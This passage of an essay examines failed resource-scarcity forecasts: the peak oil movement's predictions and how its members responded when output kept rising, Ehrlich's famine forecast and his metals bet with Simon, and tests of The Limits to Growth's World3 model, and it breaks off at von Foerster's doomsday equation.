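The money came from the price of oil, which Hubbert's equation also leaves out. A high price makes costly oil worth drilling and so raises the URR. It also reduces consumption, so any given total takes longer to become half depleted. Forecasters had already overlooked this effect on consumption in the 1970s. Hubbert calculated in 1977 that world output would peak in 1996 if it kept growing without constraint, and Harry Warman of BP predicted in 1979 that output outside the communist countries would peak around 1985. Both assumed that demand would keep climbing, but the price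 shocks of that decade cut it. Bentley and colleagues estimate that most of the early forecasts would have put the peak of conventional oil at 2005–2010 if they had allowed for this.

Boyle and Bentley (2008) still argued in *Global oil depletion* that once discovery in a region has slowed, price and technology are generally only "second-order drivers" of its output. This describes an ageing oil field reasonably well, but it was a poor guide to the world's supply of liquid fuel, because buyers can use petrol made from oil found in any kind of rock.

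### Reading too much into a short record

Many forecasters relied on a pattern in a few years' data and assumed that geology had caused it. Resilience's *World Oil Production Forecast* (2009), for example, dated the peak of world crude production to July 2008, at 74.74 million barrels a day. It noted that output had since dropped to about 72 million and predicted that it would fall by a further 2.2 million barrels a day every year. But the drop had coincided with the worst recession in decades, and by 2011 crude output was back at the supposed peak, averaging 74.7 million barrels a day.

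Lynch's article in the Oil & Gas Journal describes subtler errors. Laherrère had observed that the first 1,920 exploratory wells in the Middle East found 723 billion barrels by 1980, while the next 1,760 found only 32 billion, and concluded that the region had little oil left to find. Lynch replied that the wells were in different places. After 1980, war and then sanctions held back drilling in Iran and Iraq, while exploration increased in less promising countries such as Yemen, Oman and Syria. Comparing early wells in Saudi Arabia with later ones in Yemen is a poor way to estimate how much oil remains in Saudi Arabia.

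Lynch also tested the forecasters' practice of estimating a field's total output by extending its decline in a straight line. Britain publishes production figures for every field, so anyone could check the method. It gave a clear estimate for only seven of 21 large British fields, and some of the others later produced more than the limit it had indicated.

He was less reliable about what would happen next. He mocked Campbell for having predicted rapid decline in the North Sea, because British output had been falling by less than 2% a year, but output more than halved over the following decade. Campbell had predicted the decline too early. In Resilience's *Reflection on Colin Campbell's 1999 predictions* (2004), a reader compared his forecasts for individual countries with the outcomes and found the model fairly accurate but more often early than late, perhaps because it underrated offshore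 drilling. Campbell's defenders replied that he didn't count deepwater oil as conventional.

Sorrell and colleagues took a position between the two camps. They thought curve-fitting was useful in well-explored regions with uniform geology and a steady history of exploration. Elsewhere, they said, analysts had paid too little attention to its limits. The estimate depends on which curve the analyst picks, and the method usually neglects growth in existing fields and can't predict new cycles of discovery or production. They concluded that these limits had made many supply forecasts too pessimistic.

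### What the pessimists got right

From 2005 to 2011 the world's crude output barely moved, with yearly averages between 72.9 and 74.7 million barrels a day (Fabius Maximus, *Lessons from the hysteria about peak oil (2005-2013)*, 2016), while the price of oil roughly doubled. That pattern fits a supply constraint, and it is close to what Campbell and Laherrère described in 1998, when they wrote that "radical increases" in price might flatten output for perhaps ten years. They expected output to decline after that, but the high price financed the shale boom instead.

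Econbrowser's *The death of peak oil* (2013) compares two predictions from 2005. The Texas oilman Boone Pickens said the world could not produce more than 84 million barrels a day. Daniel Yergin, who chaired the consulting firm Cambridge Energy Research Associates, expected "a large, unprecedented buildup of oil supply". His firm's analysis suggested that capacity could reach 101 million barrels a day by 2010. At the end of 2012 the world was producing 89.3 million, about 4 million more than when Pickens spoke. Crude accounted for only 1.7 million of the increase. Yergin's figure was for capacity rather than output, but idle wells are unlikely to explain a gap of 12 million barrels a day while prices are high. Pickens had also predicted $60 oil and $3 petrol, and prices reached both levels roughly when he expected.

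The same article shows how hard the next few years were to foresee. It said nobody was suggesting that Texas would ever get close to its 1970 output again, but by 2018 Texas had comfortably passed that level.

*Forecasting the limits to the availability and diversity of global conventional oil* (Hallock, Wu and colleagues, 2014) is the most careful defence of the pessimists. Ten years earlier, members of the same team had published a Hubbert-style model of 46 countries, with 36 scenarios instead of a single prediction. The scenarios used three estimates of the world's total oil, from 1.9 to about 3.9 trillion barrels, and various assumptions about demand and how fast countries could expand production. The predicted peaks ranged from 2004 to 2053. In the 2014 paper, the team compared these scenarios with actual world production from 2002 to 2012.

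Only scenarios that assumed the lowest total of recoverable oil stayed close to actual output. The best of these was within 0.6% in 2012, while the best scenario with a middling total was 20% too high. Conventional output had peaked in 2005, a year later than in the best scenario. In 30 of the 46 countries, which produced 77% of the oil, the lowest total also gave the best match.

This is good evidence, since the team fixed its scenarios before the outcomes were known, but it supports a narrower claim than "peak oil". The lowest total did not make a scenario accurate by itself, since one that combined it with fast-growing demand and a later decline overshot 2012 output by 9 billion barrels a year, as badly as the scenarios with the most oil. The team also defined conventional oil narrowly, leaving out heavy oil, oil from wells more than 500 metres below sea level and most polar oil. When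 companies move their money into deep water and shale, output from everything else will tend to fall, with or without geological limits. Hallock and colleagues thought it very unlikely that producers were just holding back, because the price had more than tripled. They also tried a broader definition that included deepwater and most heavy oil but not shale, and again found a peak in 2005. The easiest oil does seem to have become scarcer, much as Campbell said it would, but other oil replaced it.

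Sorrell and colleagues also considered only conventional oil, acknowledging that substitutes were critically important but beyond their scope. They judged a peak in conventional output likely before 2030, with a significant risk of one before 2020. They estimated that output from existing fields was falling by at least 4% a year, so the industry had to add about 3 million barrels a day of new capacity each year to keep output level. Producers did so, largely with the oil that the review had excluded. Bentley and colleagues, working on the same review, judged a peak before 2030 likely even with oil sands and heavy oil included. The deadline for that forecast has not yet passed.

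### The optimists' errors

People who dismissed peak oil often made forecasts that were just as bad in the other direction. In 1996 Lynch told a congressional hearing that the oil market would remain in surplus over the long term, according to ThinkProgress, the website of an opponent who testified against him. Oil had averaged about $17 a barrel the year before. In 2009 he predicted that the price would fall to $30. It did so briefly in 2016 and 2020, but it was above $100 again by the spring of 2022.

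Kevin Rietmann, who wrote on The Oil Drum as "The Dude", compared Lynch's and Campbell's mid-1990s forecasts of 2008 oil output with the actual figure, which was just under 74 million barrels a day. Mother Jones reported his findings in *Is Peak Oil a Waste of Energy?* Campbell, the famous pessimist, came closer. His forecast was 4.79 million barrels a day too low (about 6%), while Lynch's was more than 12 million too high (about 16%). The comparison comes from the peak oil movement's own website and covers a single year, shortly before shale began to matter, so it can't show which man had the better method.

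Large institutions also overestimated production. Among the no-peak forecasts that Boyle and Bentley list, the US Department of Energy expected 109 million barrels a day by 2020 and ExxonMobil expected 114 million. Even in 2025, the world produced only about 106 million by the IEA's broad measure. The IEA's 2008 forecast for 2015 was more accurate. Fabius Maximus calls it "eerily accurate", but this was partly luck, because the agency hadn't foreseen the recession and had assumed too much economic growth.

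Matthew Simmons, a Houston investment banker, argued in *Twilight in the Desert* (2005) that Saudi Arabia's oil output was close to its peak. In August 2005, with oil at about $65 a barrel, he made the best-known wager of the period, betting the New York Times columnist John Tierney $5,000 that the average price in 2010 would be at least $200 in 2005 dollars. Tierney was following the example of the economist Julian Simon, who had won a similar bet against Paul Ehrlich over metal prices, and Simon's widow, Rita, took on half of Tierney's stake.

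For a while Simmons seemed to have a chance, as oil passed $140 in the summer of 2008. Then the recession came, and the price in 2010 averaged just under $80, or about $71 in 2005 dollars. Simmons had died that August, and the colleagues handling his affairs agreed that he had lost. The terms of the bet were clear, with a number, a date and an adjustment for inflation, but they tested only the extreme version of his view. If he had bet that oil would cost more in real terms in 2010 than in August 2005, he would have won.

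## How did the peak oil movement respond when output kept rising?

Most believers continued to expect a catastrophe. In July 2013, after shale had been raising American oil production for several years, Matthew Schneider-Mayerson sent a follow-up questionnaire to people he had surveyed earlier. Bello (2021), in the review *Matthew Schneider-Mayerson, Peak Oil*, reports that only 10% had questioned their belief. The others still expected disaster, but had shifted their attention from oil to climate change.

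### Who the believers were

Schneider-Mayerson had already run two larger surveys, with about 1,000 and 600 respondents, and spent three years studying the movement's forums and gatherings. He recruited through Kunstler's blog and the blog of Kathy McMahon, a clinical psychologist who wrote as "Peak Shrink" about the distress of people who expected collapse. Between 75 and 80% of the respondents were men, and about 90% were white. Most were middle-aged and well educated.

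More than half of the respondents called themselves liberal or very liberal and only 7% conservative, yet they prepared much as right-wing survivalists do. Three-quarters stockpiled goods, 53% drove less, 32% bought a more efficient car and a fifth changed occupation. Some bought land or precious metals. According to Bello, more than half had never met another believer in person, and 26 had left a partner because of their convictions.

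Schneider-Mayerson blames decades of individualist politics for leading people who saw a collective danger to look for private solutions. He also blames the internet, which let believers find each other without organising, and disaster films, reporting that 78% of his respondents had seen *Independence Day*. That figure is weak evidence by itself, because the film was one of the most popular of its decade and he offers no comparison with people who didn't believe in peak oil. In a review of *Peak Oil*, Kaminski suggests, more plausibly, that films gave believers a picture of the collapse but weren't their reason for expecting one.

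Surveys of these two blogs' readers provide little information about the geologists and engineers who argued over production data elsewhere. The movement's size is also unknown. Schneider-Mayerson estimated it at over 200,000 Americans, but a profile by his college, also titled *Peak Oil*, gives his estimate as "over 100,000".

Alice Friedemann, who joined the movement in 2000, objects in Energy Skeptic's *Review of Schneider-Mayerson* that he treats a scientific argument as a cult. She dislikes his word "peakist", which reminds her of creationists calling biologists "Darwinists". She had never heard of McMahon, and asks why Schneider-Mayerson leaves out Campbell, Deffeyes and other scientists. She also denies that believers avoided politics. San Francisco, Portland and Oakland had peak oil task forces, and the mayor of Denver gave a keynote speech at a 2005 conference of the Association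 for the Study of Peak Oil (ASPO), the forecasters' main organisation. Resilience's *Peaksters on the Potomac* (2006) describes a May 2006 conference in Washington, sponsored by the University of Maryland, where politicians, executives and scientists heard the case for peak oil.

These examples show that the movement had activists, but a few hundred of them would be consistent with the survey results. Friedemann partly concedes the point, saying that most people who came to the Oakland group's meetings never returned and that the subject is "too depressing" to catch on. She also thinks there is no solution to campaign for.

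The 10% figure from 2013 probably understates the share who had given up on peak oil, because people who had lost interest were less likely to answer a questionnaire about it. Also, oil cost around $100 a barrel that summer, and world crude output was only about 2% above its 2005 level, so a believer could reasonably have thought that the shortage was just late. Asking again in early 2016, when oil briefly fell to $30, would have been a harder test of that belief.

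### Keeping the forecast, or letting it go

Some members defended the forecast by treating it as a claim about conventional oil alone. Bart Anderson, an editor of Energy Bulletin, did this in a comment in Resilience's *The end of peak oil?* (2013). He wrote that peak oil thinkers had predicted that conventional oil would peak, that companies would turn to costlier and dirtier sources, and that prices would stay high, and he asked whether this hadn't happened. It largely had at the time, although prices collapsed a year later. He also said the aim was never "to win a bet about a certain level of oil production". His summary leaves out the economic collapse that many believers had expected.

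Chapman does the same at greater length in *The end of Peak Oil?*. He defines peak oil as the maximum output of conventional oil and concludes that the peak has arrived. But his table of people who predicted an early peak includes Rembrandt Koppelaar, whose forecast covered all liquid fuels. Deffeyes had said that world oil production would never pass its 2005 level, and Chapman supports him by citing Hallock and colleagues' finding that narrowly defined conventional oil peaked that year. A reader of the table can't tell which forecasts failed and which are arguably right.

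Other forecasters moved the date. Chris Skrebowski, who kept a list of large new oil projects, said in 2004 that the peak would come in 2007 or 2008. A year later, he changed this to after 2010. That was an ordinary revision, since he had new data and changed the date before it passed. Friedemann's revision is harder to defend. In a later post on Energy Skeptic, she wrote that conventional and unconventional oil together had peaked in 2018, citing American government figures. World supply fell in 2020 because of the pandemic, but by 2025 it was well above its 2018 level. Since she had included unconventional oil, she can't defend the claim by saying it covered only conventional oil.

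Another response was to give up the date but defend the warning. In *Peak Oil, 20 Years Later* (2018), which contains the conclusions of a journal article he published the next year, Ugo Bardi, a chemist at the University of Florence and a member of ASPO, accepts that forecasters missed the date of the world peak and misjudged unconventional oil. But he says they gave "a valuable warning of difficulties to come". Its value depends on what people did about it. Someone who bought an efficient car in 2005 was well prepared for the oil prices of 2008, but someone who gave up a career because they were told industrial society was about to collapse received bad advice.

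Many organisations turned to other topics. The Post Carbon Institute took over Energy Bulletin, renamed it Resilience.org, and moved towards general environmentalism. The Transition movement, which had tried to prepare whole towns for life with less oil, kept going, but Greer says its American branch was stagnating by 2016. Some of the pressure to change came from sympathisers. In a post carried by Resilience.org, one peak oil blogger complained about readers who told him that fracking had disproved peak oil and that he should therefore start talking about climate change.

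Peak oil writers who turned to climate change weren't necessarily evading their failed prediction, because the evidence for climate change never depended on the date of peak oil. Richard Heinberg, the movement's best-known writer after Kunstler, concluded in his 2013 book *Snake Oil* that there was enough fossil fuel to cause a climate catastrophe, but too little cheap, high-quality fuel to keep the world economy growing much longer. A favourable review in the *Falls Church News-Press*, *The Peak Oil Crisis* (2013), calls these thoughts "somewhat contradictory". The two claims are consistent if the remaining fuel is plentiful but expensive. But anyone who holds both views can find confirmation whether output rises or falls, unless they also predict how fast prices will rise and when growth will stop.

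The Guardian columnist George Monbiot left the movement publicly in July 2012 with a column titled "We were wrong on peak oil. There's enough to fry us all". Our World's *By George we are all going to fry*, an admirer's reply, notes that the column drew nearly 900 comments. Monbiot changed his mind partly because of a new report by Leonardo Maugeri, a former oil executive, who forecast a sharp rise in production capacity and warned that prices might collapse. No one could yet check the forecast, but prices did collapse within three years. Heinberg's *Peak Denial* attacked the same report as the latest in a string of premature obituaries for peak oil.

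Stuart Staniford, a former editor of The Oil Drum, came closest to simply accepting the evidence. In Resilience's *What The Oil Drum meant* (2013), he wrote that the world had clearly not passed peak oil and that nobody could tell when it would. He added that no one, himself included, had predicted the previous eight years perfectly.

### Why The Oil Drum closed

Staniford wrote that assessment because The Oil Drum was shutting down. The site had started in 2005 and become the movement's main forum for technical argument. On 3 July 2013, Rembrandt (2013) announced for the board in *An End to Eight Years of The Oil Drum* that the site would publish nothing new after that month. He said that the dwindling number of contributors left too few good articles and that the site was expensive to run.

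Readers offered money, articles and free servers in the comments. A staff member who wrote as Leanan turned them down, saying that money wasn't the main problem and that the staff had already made large changes two years earlier to avoid closing. The staff also wouldn't hand the site to someone else, because they couldn't agree on what it should become. Leanan asked whether they should choose "a doomer or a cornucopian" ("cornucopian" was the movement's word for someone who expects endless abundance), and whether the new owner should be for or against nuclear power. The staff preferred to call the closure a hiatus.

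Outsiders had a simpler explanation, which was that technology had defeated the theory. Salon asked The Oil Drum whether fracking had killed it, and a Reuters column that month carried the headline *Technology vanquishes the peak-oilers, again* (2013). Klare (2014), in *Have the Obits for Peak Oil Come Too Soon?*, recalls eulogies for the theory coming "fast and furious" throughout 2013. Rising output gave this view some support, as American crude production that year was 24% higher than ten years before. Even a Common Dreams (2014) article arguing that the boom would not last acknowledged the increase.

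But events had not refuted the whole theory by July 2013. One reader pointed out that American crude had risen back above $100 a barrel on the day of the announcement. Some readers thought the site was closing just as things got interesting, which was a defensible view while world crude output was still on its long plateau.

Staniford's account reconciles the two explanations. It suggests that the missed forecast bored The Oil Drum's writers more than it discredited the site. The Oil Drum was a place to argue about whether production was about to fall, and each year that it didn't, contributors had less new to say. Staniford still graphed world production every month, and said it had become like "watching paint dry". One reader who had been there from the start wrote that he had stopped commenting years earlier because there was nothing new to learn.

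The editors also made the shortage of articles worse. A former editor said in the comments that she had submitted several pieces since leaving, but they had not appeared, apparently because they were controversial. Another contributor said that the editors had rejected his article too quickly to have read it. A third wanted the site to spend less time on dating the peak and more on how societies would cope afterwards. Leanan replied that this would have meant choosing an ideology, which such a varied staff could not do. The staff had agreed on a question about data, and when it became dull they had no other question to replace it.

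While it lasted, The Oil Drum did work that was hard to find elsewhere. Anderson describes dozens of professionals, many from the oil industry, spending hundreds of unpaid hours on public analysis, and compares the experience to "an ongoing graduate seminar". John Kingston of Platts, a company that reports oil prices, recalled that The Oil Drum always placed above his firm in a ranking of Twitter accounts. When BP's Macondo well blew out in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, people with no interest in peak oil came to the site to understand what was happening, and some stayed for years.

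The readers who thanked the staff had used what they learned in opposite ways. One had cut his carbon emissions from ten tonnes to one and moved to a community that used no fossil fuels. An engineer had learned enough to discuss shale with a chief executive at a job interview, and now helped produce oil and gas "while it yet flows". A member of a Vancouver group thought becoming irrelevant had always been the best outcome he could hope for. He had once imagined society would hit a wall, but now put its chances at about even.

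The staff also left the archive open so that anyone could see what they had got right and, in Leanan's words, "laugh at what we got wrong". It contains many mistakes. A contributor called Ace published a series of forecasts that each showed world output starting to plunge around the day he made the forecast. In one, he expected oil to pass $200 a barrel by the end of 2012.

### Three explanations from inside

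Staniford, Greer and Bardi each tried to work out what had happened, and they disagree about whether the theory, the strategy or the audience was at fault.

Staniford thinks the loudest supporters and the loudest opponents of peak oil theory were both too extreme. He puts Ace at one end of the debate and Yergin at the other, and says the various "moderates" came closest. This is right up to 2013, since output had neither plunged nor surged. But Staniford doesn't name any moderates or give their numbers, and once the result is known, it is easy to find a middle position that was correct.

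Staniford's own forecasts are a better test, because he made them before the outcome. He saw "little prospect" that oil would fall below $100 for any sustained period, since Saudi Arabia needed roughly that much to balance its budget and could cut production to get it. Oil fell below $100 the next year. In June 2017 it was around $55, according to MetaFilter's *Moving from peaking to booming* (2017), although almost every major OPEC country needed more than that to balance its budget. Staniford was right that exporters needed a high price, but they would not or could not keep it there. He also predicted that the rich countries of the OECD would never again use as much oil as in 2005, and so far they haven't. He was good at spotting trends already under way, but like many others in the movement, he assumed that an expensive plateau would last.

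In his essay on why the peak oil movement failed, mirrored on Archdruid Mirror, Greer says that members combined sound facts about a finite resource with an unexamined assumption that geology, not economics, would decide how fast the remaining oil came out. If so, prices should have risen until nobody could ignore them. Instead, high prices cut demand and brought out costlier oil, and low prices did the reverse, so prices swung wildly rather than making the steady climb the movement had prepared for.

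This fits the record better than the movement's standard story, and it matches the criticisms economists had made all along. But Greer wrongly dates the second price spike to 2014 and 2015, when the price was collapsing. He also says marginal producers could not make money below $80 a barrel, yet by 2017 American shale companies were profitable at about $55. He saw that high prices lead companies to produce more oil, but missed how quickly they would learn to produce it at lower cost.

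He also criticizes the movement for waiting for events to prove it right. ASPO's American branch opened its Washington lobbying office before securing the money to keep it running. Transition groups tried to get town governments to adopt plans that would be ready when the shortage became obvious, which never happened. Popular books such as Kunstler's had attracted an audience, but nobody followed up with it. He argues that failed predictions alone need not have ended the movement, since economists and political pundits survive them all the time.

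The comparison with economists isn't quite fair, because an economist who gets a recession wrong still has a university post and other subjects to write about, while a peak oil organisation had little else to offer. Greer's two criticisms are also in tension. If the movement was wrong about prices, better outreach would have spread the mistake and disappointed more people. A larger campaign would have helped only if it had presented a corrected forecast.

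Bardi mostly blames the audience. In his view, the idea that depletion could limit growth was incompatible with mainstream economics, and peak oil lost "not because it was 'wrong' but mainly because it was a minority opinion". He also criticises the movement for treating the peak as an apocalypse, which he says nothing in the model justified, and for stocking food and guns instead of making political proposals. But he sees no good reason in the historical data to reject the theory itself.

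Economists' belief in growth is the weakest of the three explanations, because they held it just as firmly in 2005, when the movement was gaining members, as in 2013, when it was losing them. A constant belief can't explain why interest rose and then fell, but the price of oil and the arrival of shale can. The movement's opponents also argued, correctly, that high prices would bring out more oil. Bardi replied in a 2009 paper, *Peak oil: The four stages of a new idea*, that an economy can divert only so much capital into extraction. That is true in principle, but it didn't show whether the limit was near. In his 2018 post, he still cited American output as a success for Hubbert's theory, though output passed its 1970 peak that year.

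The 2009 paper also warned that a war in the Middle East might hide the peak, because the public would blame politics for shortages that geology had helped cause. The 2026 war with Iran did cut supply, but it recovered quickly, as we would expect if the war rather than depletion had caused the shortage.

### Why earlier criticism changed so little

Several members had seen the problems early enough to act on them. In April 2007, Greer published his first essay on how economic forces would affect oil production, and he says he was far from the first to raise the subject. Bardi warned in his 2009 paper that peak oil "risks becoming a cult", and Hemenway criticised its apocalyptic side in 2010.

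Almost ten years later, Greer said the movement had already been too invested in its predictions to listen to him, because they seemed to promise public recognition and funding. Then, fifteen months after his essay, oil passed $140 a barrel, and anyone who had ignored him must have felt vindicated. The price later crashed, as his argument implied it would, but the crash came with a financial crisis that looked to many believers like the collapse they had been waiting for. Schneider-Mayerson found that they interpreted the recession "almost literally, as the end of the world". Greer thinks the movement could have saved itself by changing course at that point, but says its organisations mostly didn't consider it.

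It isn't clear who could have changed the movement's course. ASPO could revise its own forecasts, but it had no authority over thousands of blog readers who had never met. They chose which writers to follow, and gloomier or more dramatic writers had an advantage. A blogger who wrote about gold and energy complained under The Oil Drum's closing notice that a quick item on a bank losing its customers' gold drew many more readers than a long article on energy. Resilience's *Peak freaks* describes a conference where the organiser opened by criticising "prestigious insiders" who wanted political solutions and policy reforms.

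The critics also shared most of the beliefs of the people they criticised. Greer rejected sudden collapse, but he expected industrial civilisation to decline over generations and wrote in the same essay that its end would be "an ugly mess". A reader who was stockpiling food could agree with him about oil prices and still see no reason to stop.

Bardi warned against excess, but his paper shows how hard it was to allow for error. He described four stages in the public's acceptance of peak oil: never having heard of it, thinking it wrong, thinking it right but irrelevant, and claiming to have said so all along. He acknowledged that wars and politics might distract people from ever reaching the last stage. None of the stages involved discovering that the forecast was wrong, so a member of the movement could dismiss a good objection as a sign that the critic was at the second stage and would later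 move to the third.

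## How did forecasters of famine and resource collapse answer their failures?

Paul Ehrlich's famine forecast failed sooner than the oil forecasts and by a wider margin, yet he defended its argument for half a century. He opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) by declaring that the battle to feed all of humanity was over. He wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s regardless of any crash programmes, and that it was too late to prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate. The revised edition of 1971 extended the famine forecast to the end of the 1980s.

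Famines did kill a few million people in those two decades, in Bangladesh, Cambodia, Ethiopia and elsewhere. According to an online encyclopedia article on *The Population Bomb*, the world's death rate fell from 13 per 1,000 people in 1965–74 to 10 per 1,000 in 1985–90, and food consumption per person has since risen by 24% while the population has more than doubled.

India was Ehrlich's main example. He could not see how the country could feed 200 million more people by 1980. By the early 1980s it had added roughly that many, and its grain harvest had grown faster than its population. Indian farmers were already planting new high-yielding wheat when his book came out, and they harvested a record crop that year.

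The error mattered because Ehrlich wanted governments to act on the forecast. *The Population Bomb* called for population control in America "by compulsion if voluntary methods fail". It also praised a proposal by William and Paul Paddock that the United States stop sending food to countries it judged beyond saving, and the Paddocks counted India among them. If the United States had cut off that food aid, it might have caused the famine that Ehrlich predicted.

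### What the Ehrlichs conceded

Ehrlich and his wife Anne, who had co-written *The Population Bomb* without credit, reassessed the book forty years later in *The Population Bomb Revisited* (Ehrlich and Ehrlich, 2009). They conceded that the famines had been smaller than they expected and that hunger had caused no general rise in the death rate. They also admitted underestimating how much the new crops would increase harvests, though they said that many agricultural experts had done the same.

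They also regretted the book's scenarios, which they called "way off, especially in their timing". Ehrlich had written in 1968 that none of the scenarios would come true as stated, so it is fair not to score them as predictions. That defence does not apply to the famine forecast, which he made in his own voice at the front of the book, with a rough death toll and a decade.

The new crops are a better excuse, since they prevented hunger on an enormous scale. But Ehrlich had said that no crash programme could prevent the famines, so the success of one counts against his forecast. He also cannot claim that his warning averted the catastrophe, because the plant breeders had started work more than twenty years before he wrote.

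The Ehrlichs also changed what they were counting. They wrote that perhaps 300 million people had died of hunger and related diseases since 1968. That is about 7 million a year, largely from chronic hunger among the very poor, which was common long before the book. The book's forecast of "hundreds of millions" of deaths in one decade would mean at least 20 million a year.

They still concluded that their basic message was "even more important today than it was forty years ago". They thought the book's most serious flaw might be that it was too optimistic, because it said too little about dangers such as climate change. They had a point about the climate, but the book's forecast about food was still wrong.

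Ehrlich kept to this position in interviews. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Birth dearth' worries pale in comparison to overpopulation* reports that he credited the steep fall in birth rates since 1972 to schooling, contraception, new jobs for women and the cost of large families. He still wanted the population to shrink to between 1.5 and 2 billion. In 2015 he told the New York Times that his language would be "even more apocalyptic today". He also said that ecologists think about timing differently from other people, which might excuse an undated forecast of ruin, but his forecast had specified the decade.

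### The bet with Julian Simon

Ehrlich could not move the deadline of his bet with the economist Julian Simon. In 1980 Simon, who believed that human ingenuity made resources cheaper over time, invited anyone who disagreed to pick any raw materials and any date more than a year away. Ehrlich and two colleagues, John Holdren and John Harte, picked copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten. On paper they bought $200 worth of each at the prices of 29 September 1980. If the same quantities cost more than $1,000 ten years later, after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay them the difference, and if they cost less, they would pay him.

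The world gained about 800 million people in those ten years, and all five metals became cheaper in real terms. The basket had lost more than half its value, so Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07.

After losing his bet with Julian Simon on metal prices, Paul Ehrlich said that Simon had goaded him and his colleagues into betting on something of marginal importance, and that the recession of the early 1980s had cut demand for metals. There was a recession, as there was when peak oil forecasters used the same excuse, but anyone who bets on prices takes that risk. His complaint about the bet's importance is stronger, because we can learn very little about soil, fisheries or the climate from the price of tin, although that was equally true when he accepted the bet.

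Simon's admirers have treated the result as proof that technology will beat scarcity. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009), in *Luck or Skill?*, tested this by following the price of the same bundle of metals from 1900 to 2007. Ehrlich would have won most of the bets over that period, and by a wide margin. Simon was lucky in his starting date, because the commodity booms of the 1970s had left prices high in 1980.

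The study doesn't show that Ehrlich was right either. The period from 1900 to 2007 contains over ninety possible ten-year bets but only about ten that don't overlap, so a single war or boom decides many of them. Even a century of rising metal prices wouldn't show that people had starved.

A single bet of this kind should shift an onlooker's view only moderately, and it falls far short of refuting Ehrlich. Suppose the metals had a 70% chance of getting cheaper if Simon's general view was right, and a 30% chance if Ehrlich's was. Someone who thought the two views equally likely before the bet should have given Ehrlich's a 30% chance after Simon won.

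Emmett and Grabowski (2022), in *Better lucky than good*, analyse Simon's bet with Ehrlich as a short sale, in which an investor sells borrowed goods and profits if the price falls before buying them back. On their analysis, Simon took a needless risk by letting his opponents choose only five metals, because the prices of so few could rise by chance. They argue that he should have bet on falling prices for as many resources as possible, and that Ehrlich would still have lost with a broader basket in that decade.

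In 1995 Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a list of new bets on trends such as global temperature, carbon dioxide and the amount of rice grown per person. *Truth Serum*, a post on the blog Bet On It, recounts that Simon refused them all because he thought they weren't really about human welfare. He compared his position to predicting better performances at the next Olympics, and complained that his opponents wanted to bet on the state of the track. Ehrlich would have won at least the bets on temperature and carbon dioxide. Each side wanted to bet on measures that suited its theory, and they never agreed on one that would test whether environmental damage would eventually make people worse off, which was their actual disagreement.

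### The Limits to Growth

The central forecast of *The Limits to Growth* (1972) was for the twenty-first century, though the book is often listed with *The Population Bomb* as a failed prophecy. Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and two co-authors wrote *Limits* at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for the Club of Rome, an international group of businessmen, officials and scientists. They based it on World3, a computer model of the whole planet.

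The World3 computer model starts in 1900 with quantities such as population, industrial capital, farmland, pollution and non-renewable resources. At each step, it uses these to calculate births, deaths, investment, harvests and so on, then updates the quantities. In the "standard run", in which people behave much as they always have, industry grows until the best resources are gone. Extracting the rest takes more and more capital, which leaves less to replace worn-out factories. Once factories wear out faster than companies replace them, industrial output falls, farms lose the fertiliser and machinery they depend on, and the death rate rises. Because many effects are delayed, growth passes the level the planet can support before anything stops it.

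*The Limits to Growth* also reported runs with different assumptions. With twice the resources, pollution caused the collapse instead. In other runs, people limited births and investment early enough for the world to settle at a stable level. *The Limits to Growth* said that its graphs were not exact predictions for particular years, but it concluded that the world would reach its limits within a hundred years if growth continued unchanged.

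Critics often say that *The Limits to Growth* (1972) predicted the world would run out of oil by 1992. The date comes from a table in the book that calculated how long known reserves would last if consumption kept growing, which was 20 years for oil. Another column assumed reserves were five times larger and gave 50 years. Neither figure was a forecast from World3, the book's computer model.

A group at the University of Sussex made a stronger criticism in a 1973 book. They showed that the collapse depended on treating technological progress as limited while population and industry grew exponentially. When they let resource discovery, recycling and pollution control improve by one or two per cent a year, the collapse was postponed indefinitely. One of them, Christopher Freeman, called the model "Malthus with a computer", after the economist who argued in 1798 that population outgrows food.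 The Meadows group replied that new technology costs money, takes time to spread and can't improve for ever. The Sussex runs showed that the collapse followed from an assumption about progress that the Meadows group had not established, though they did not prove that progress would continue. World3, like Hubbert's equation, also left out prices.

*Beyond the Limits*, the 1992 sequel to *The Limits to Growth*, argued that humanity had already gone past the planet's limits, and it used largely the same model.

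Several researchers have since compared World3's runs with what happened. Graham Turner, an Australian physicist, found that the data best fitted a run that ends in collapse. *Update to limits to growth* (Herrington, 2021) found that two runs fitted best. In both, growth stops within about a decade of the study, but only one ends in collapse. The run with the mildest declines fitted worst, though Herrington says the differences between runs were rarely big. She concludes from this that it is "almost, but not yet, too late" to change course.

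That conclusion depends much more on the model than on the data. All the runs show the world growing until about now, so fifty years of growth can barely distinguish a run that collapses from one that levels off. Suppose a collapse model and a no-collapse model each gave a 90% chance of the growth that occurred up to 2020. By Bayes' rule, someone who gave the collapse model a 50% probability beforehand should still give it 50%. The match is evidence against models that got the growth wrong, but it can't show what comes next, just as a good fit to past oil production couldn't show when production would peak.

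Non-renewable resources and persistent pollution, the quantities that cause the collapse, are also the hardest to check. Pasqualino, Jones and colleagues (2015) note in *Understanding Global Systems Today* that available data don't allow an easy assessment of either. A researcher can therefore match population and food output closely while guessing at resources and pollution.

The model's predicted turning points are now arriving, so a better test is possible. Resilience puts them in the mid-2020s for industrial output and the mid-2030s for population. *Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel et al., 2023) adjusted the model's parameters to fit recent data and found the same collapse, with most of the peaks higher and a few years later. Because the model had been tuned to past data, its fit to those data is no evidence for it, and refitting any collapse model to a world that had kept growing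 would produce a later peak.

But their curve can be proved wrong. According to *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?*, an article on the blog The Seneca Effect, it implied a significant slump in the world economy by 2025 at the latest, and motor vehicle production has not shown a matching decline. Vehicles are only one industry, so this is a small miss so far. If industrial output as a whole is still rising in the early 2030s, the standard run will have failed on its main claim, and another recalibration should not excuse that failure.

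### Von Foerster's doomsday equation

Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois, named an exact day. In November 1960 he and two colleagues, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published a paper in *Science* entitled "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They had fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. Where *N* is the population and *t* the year, their result was

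N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

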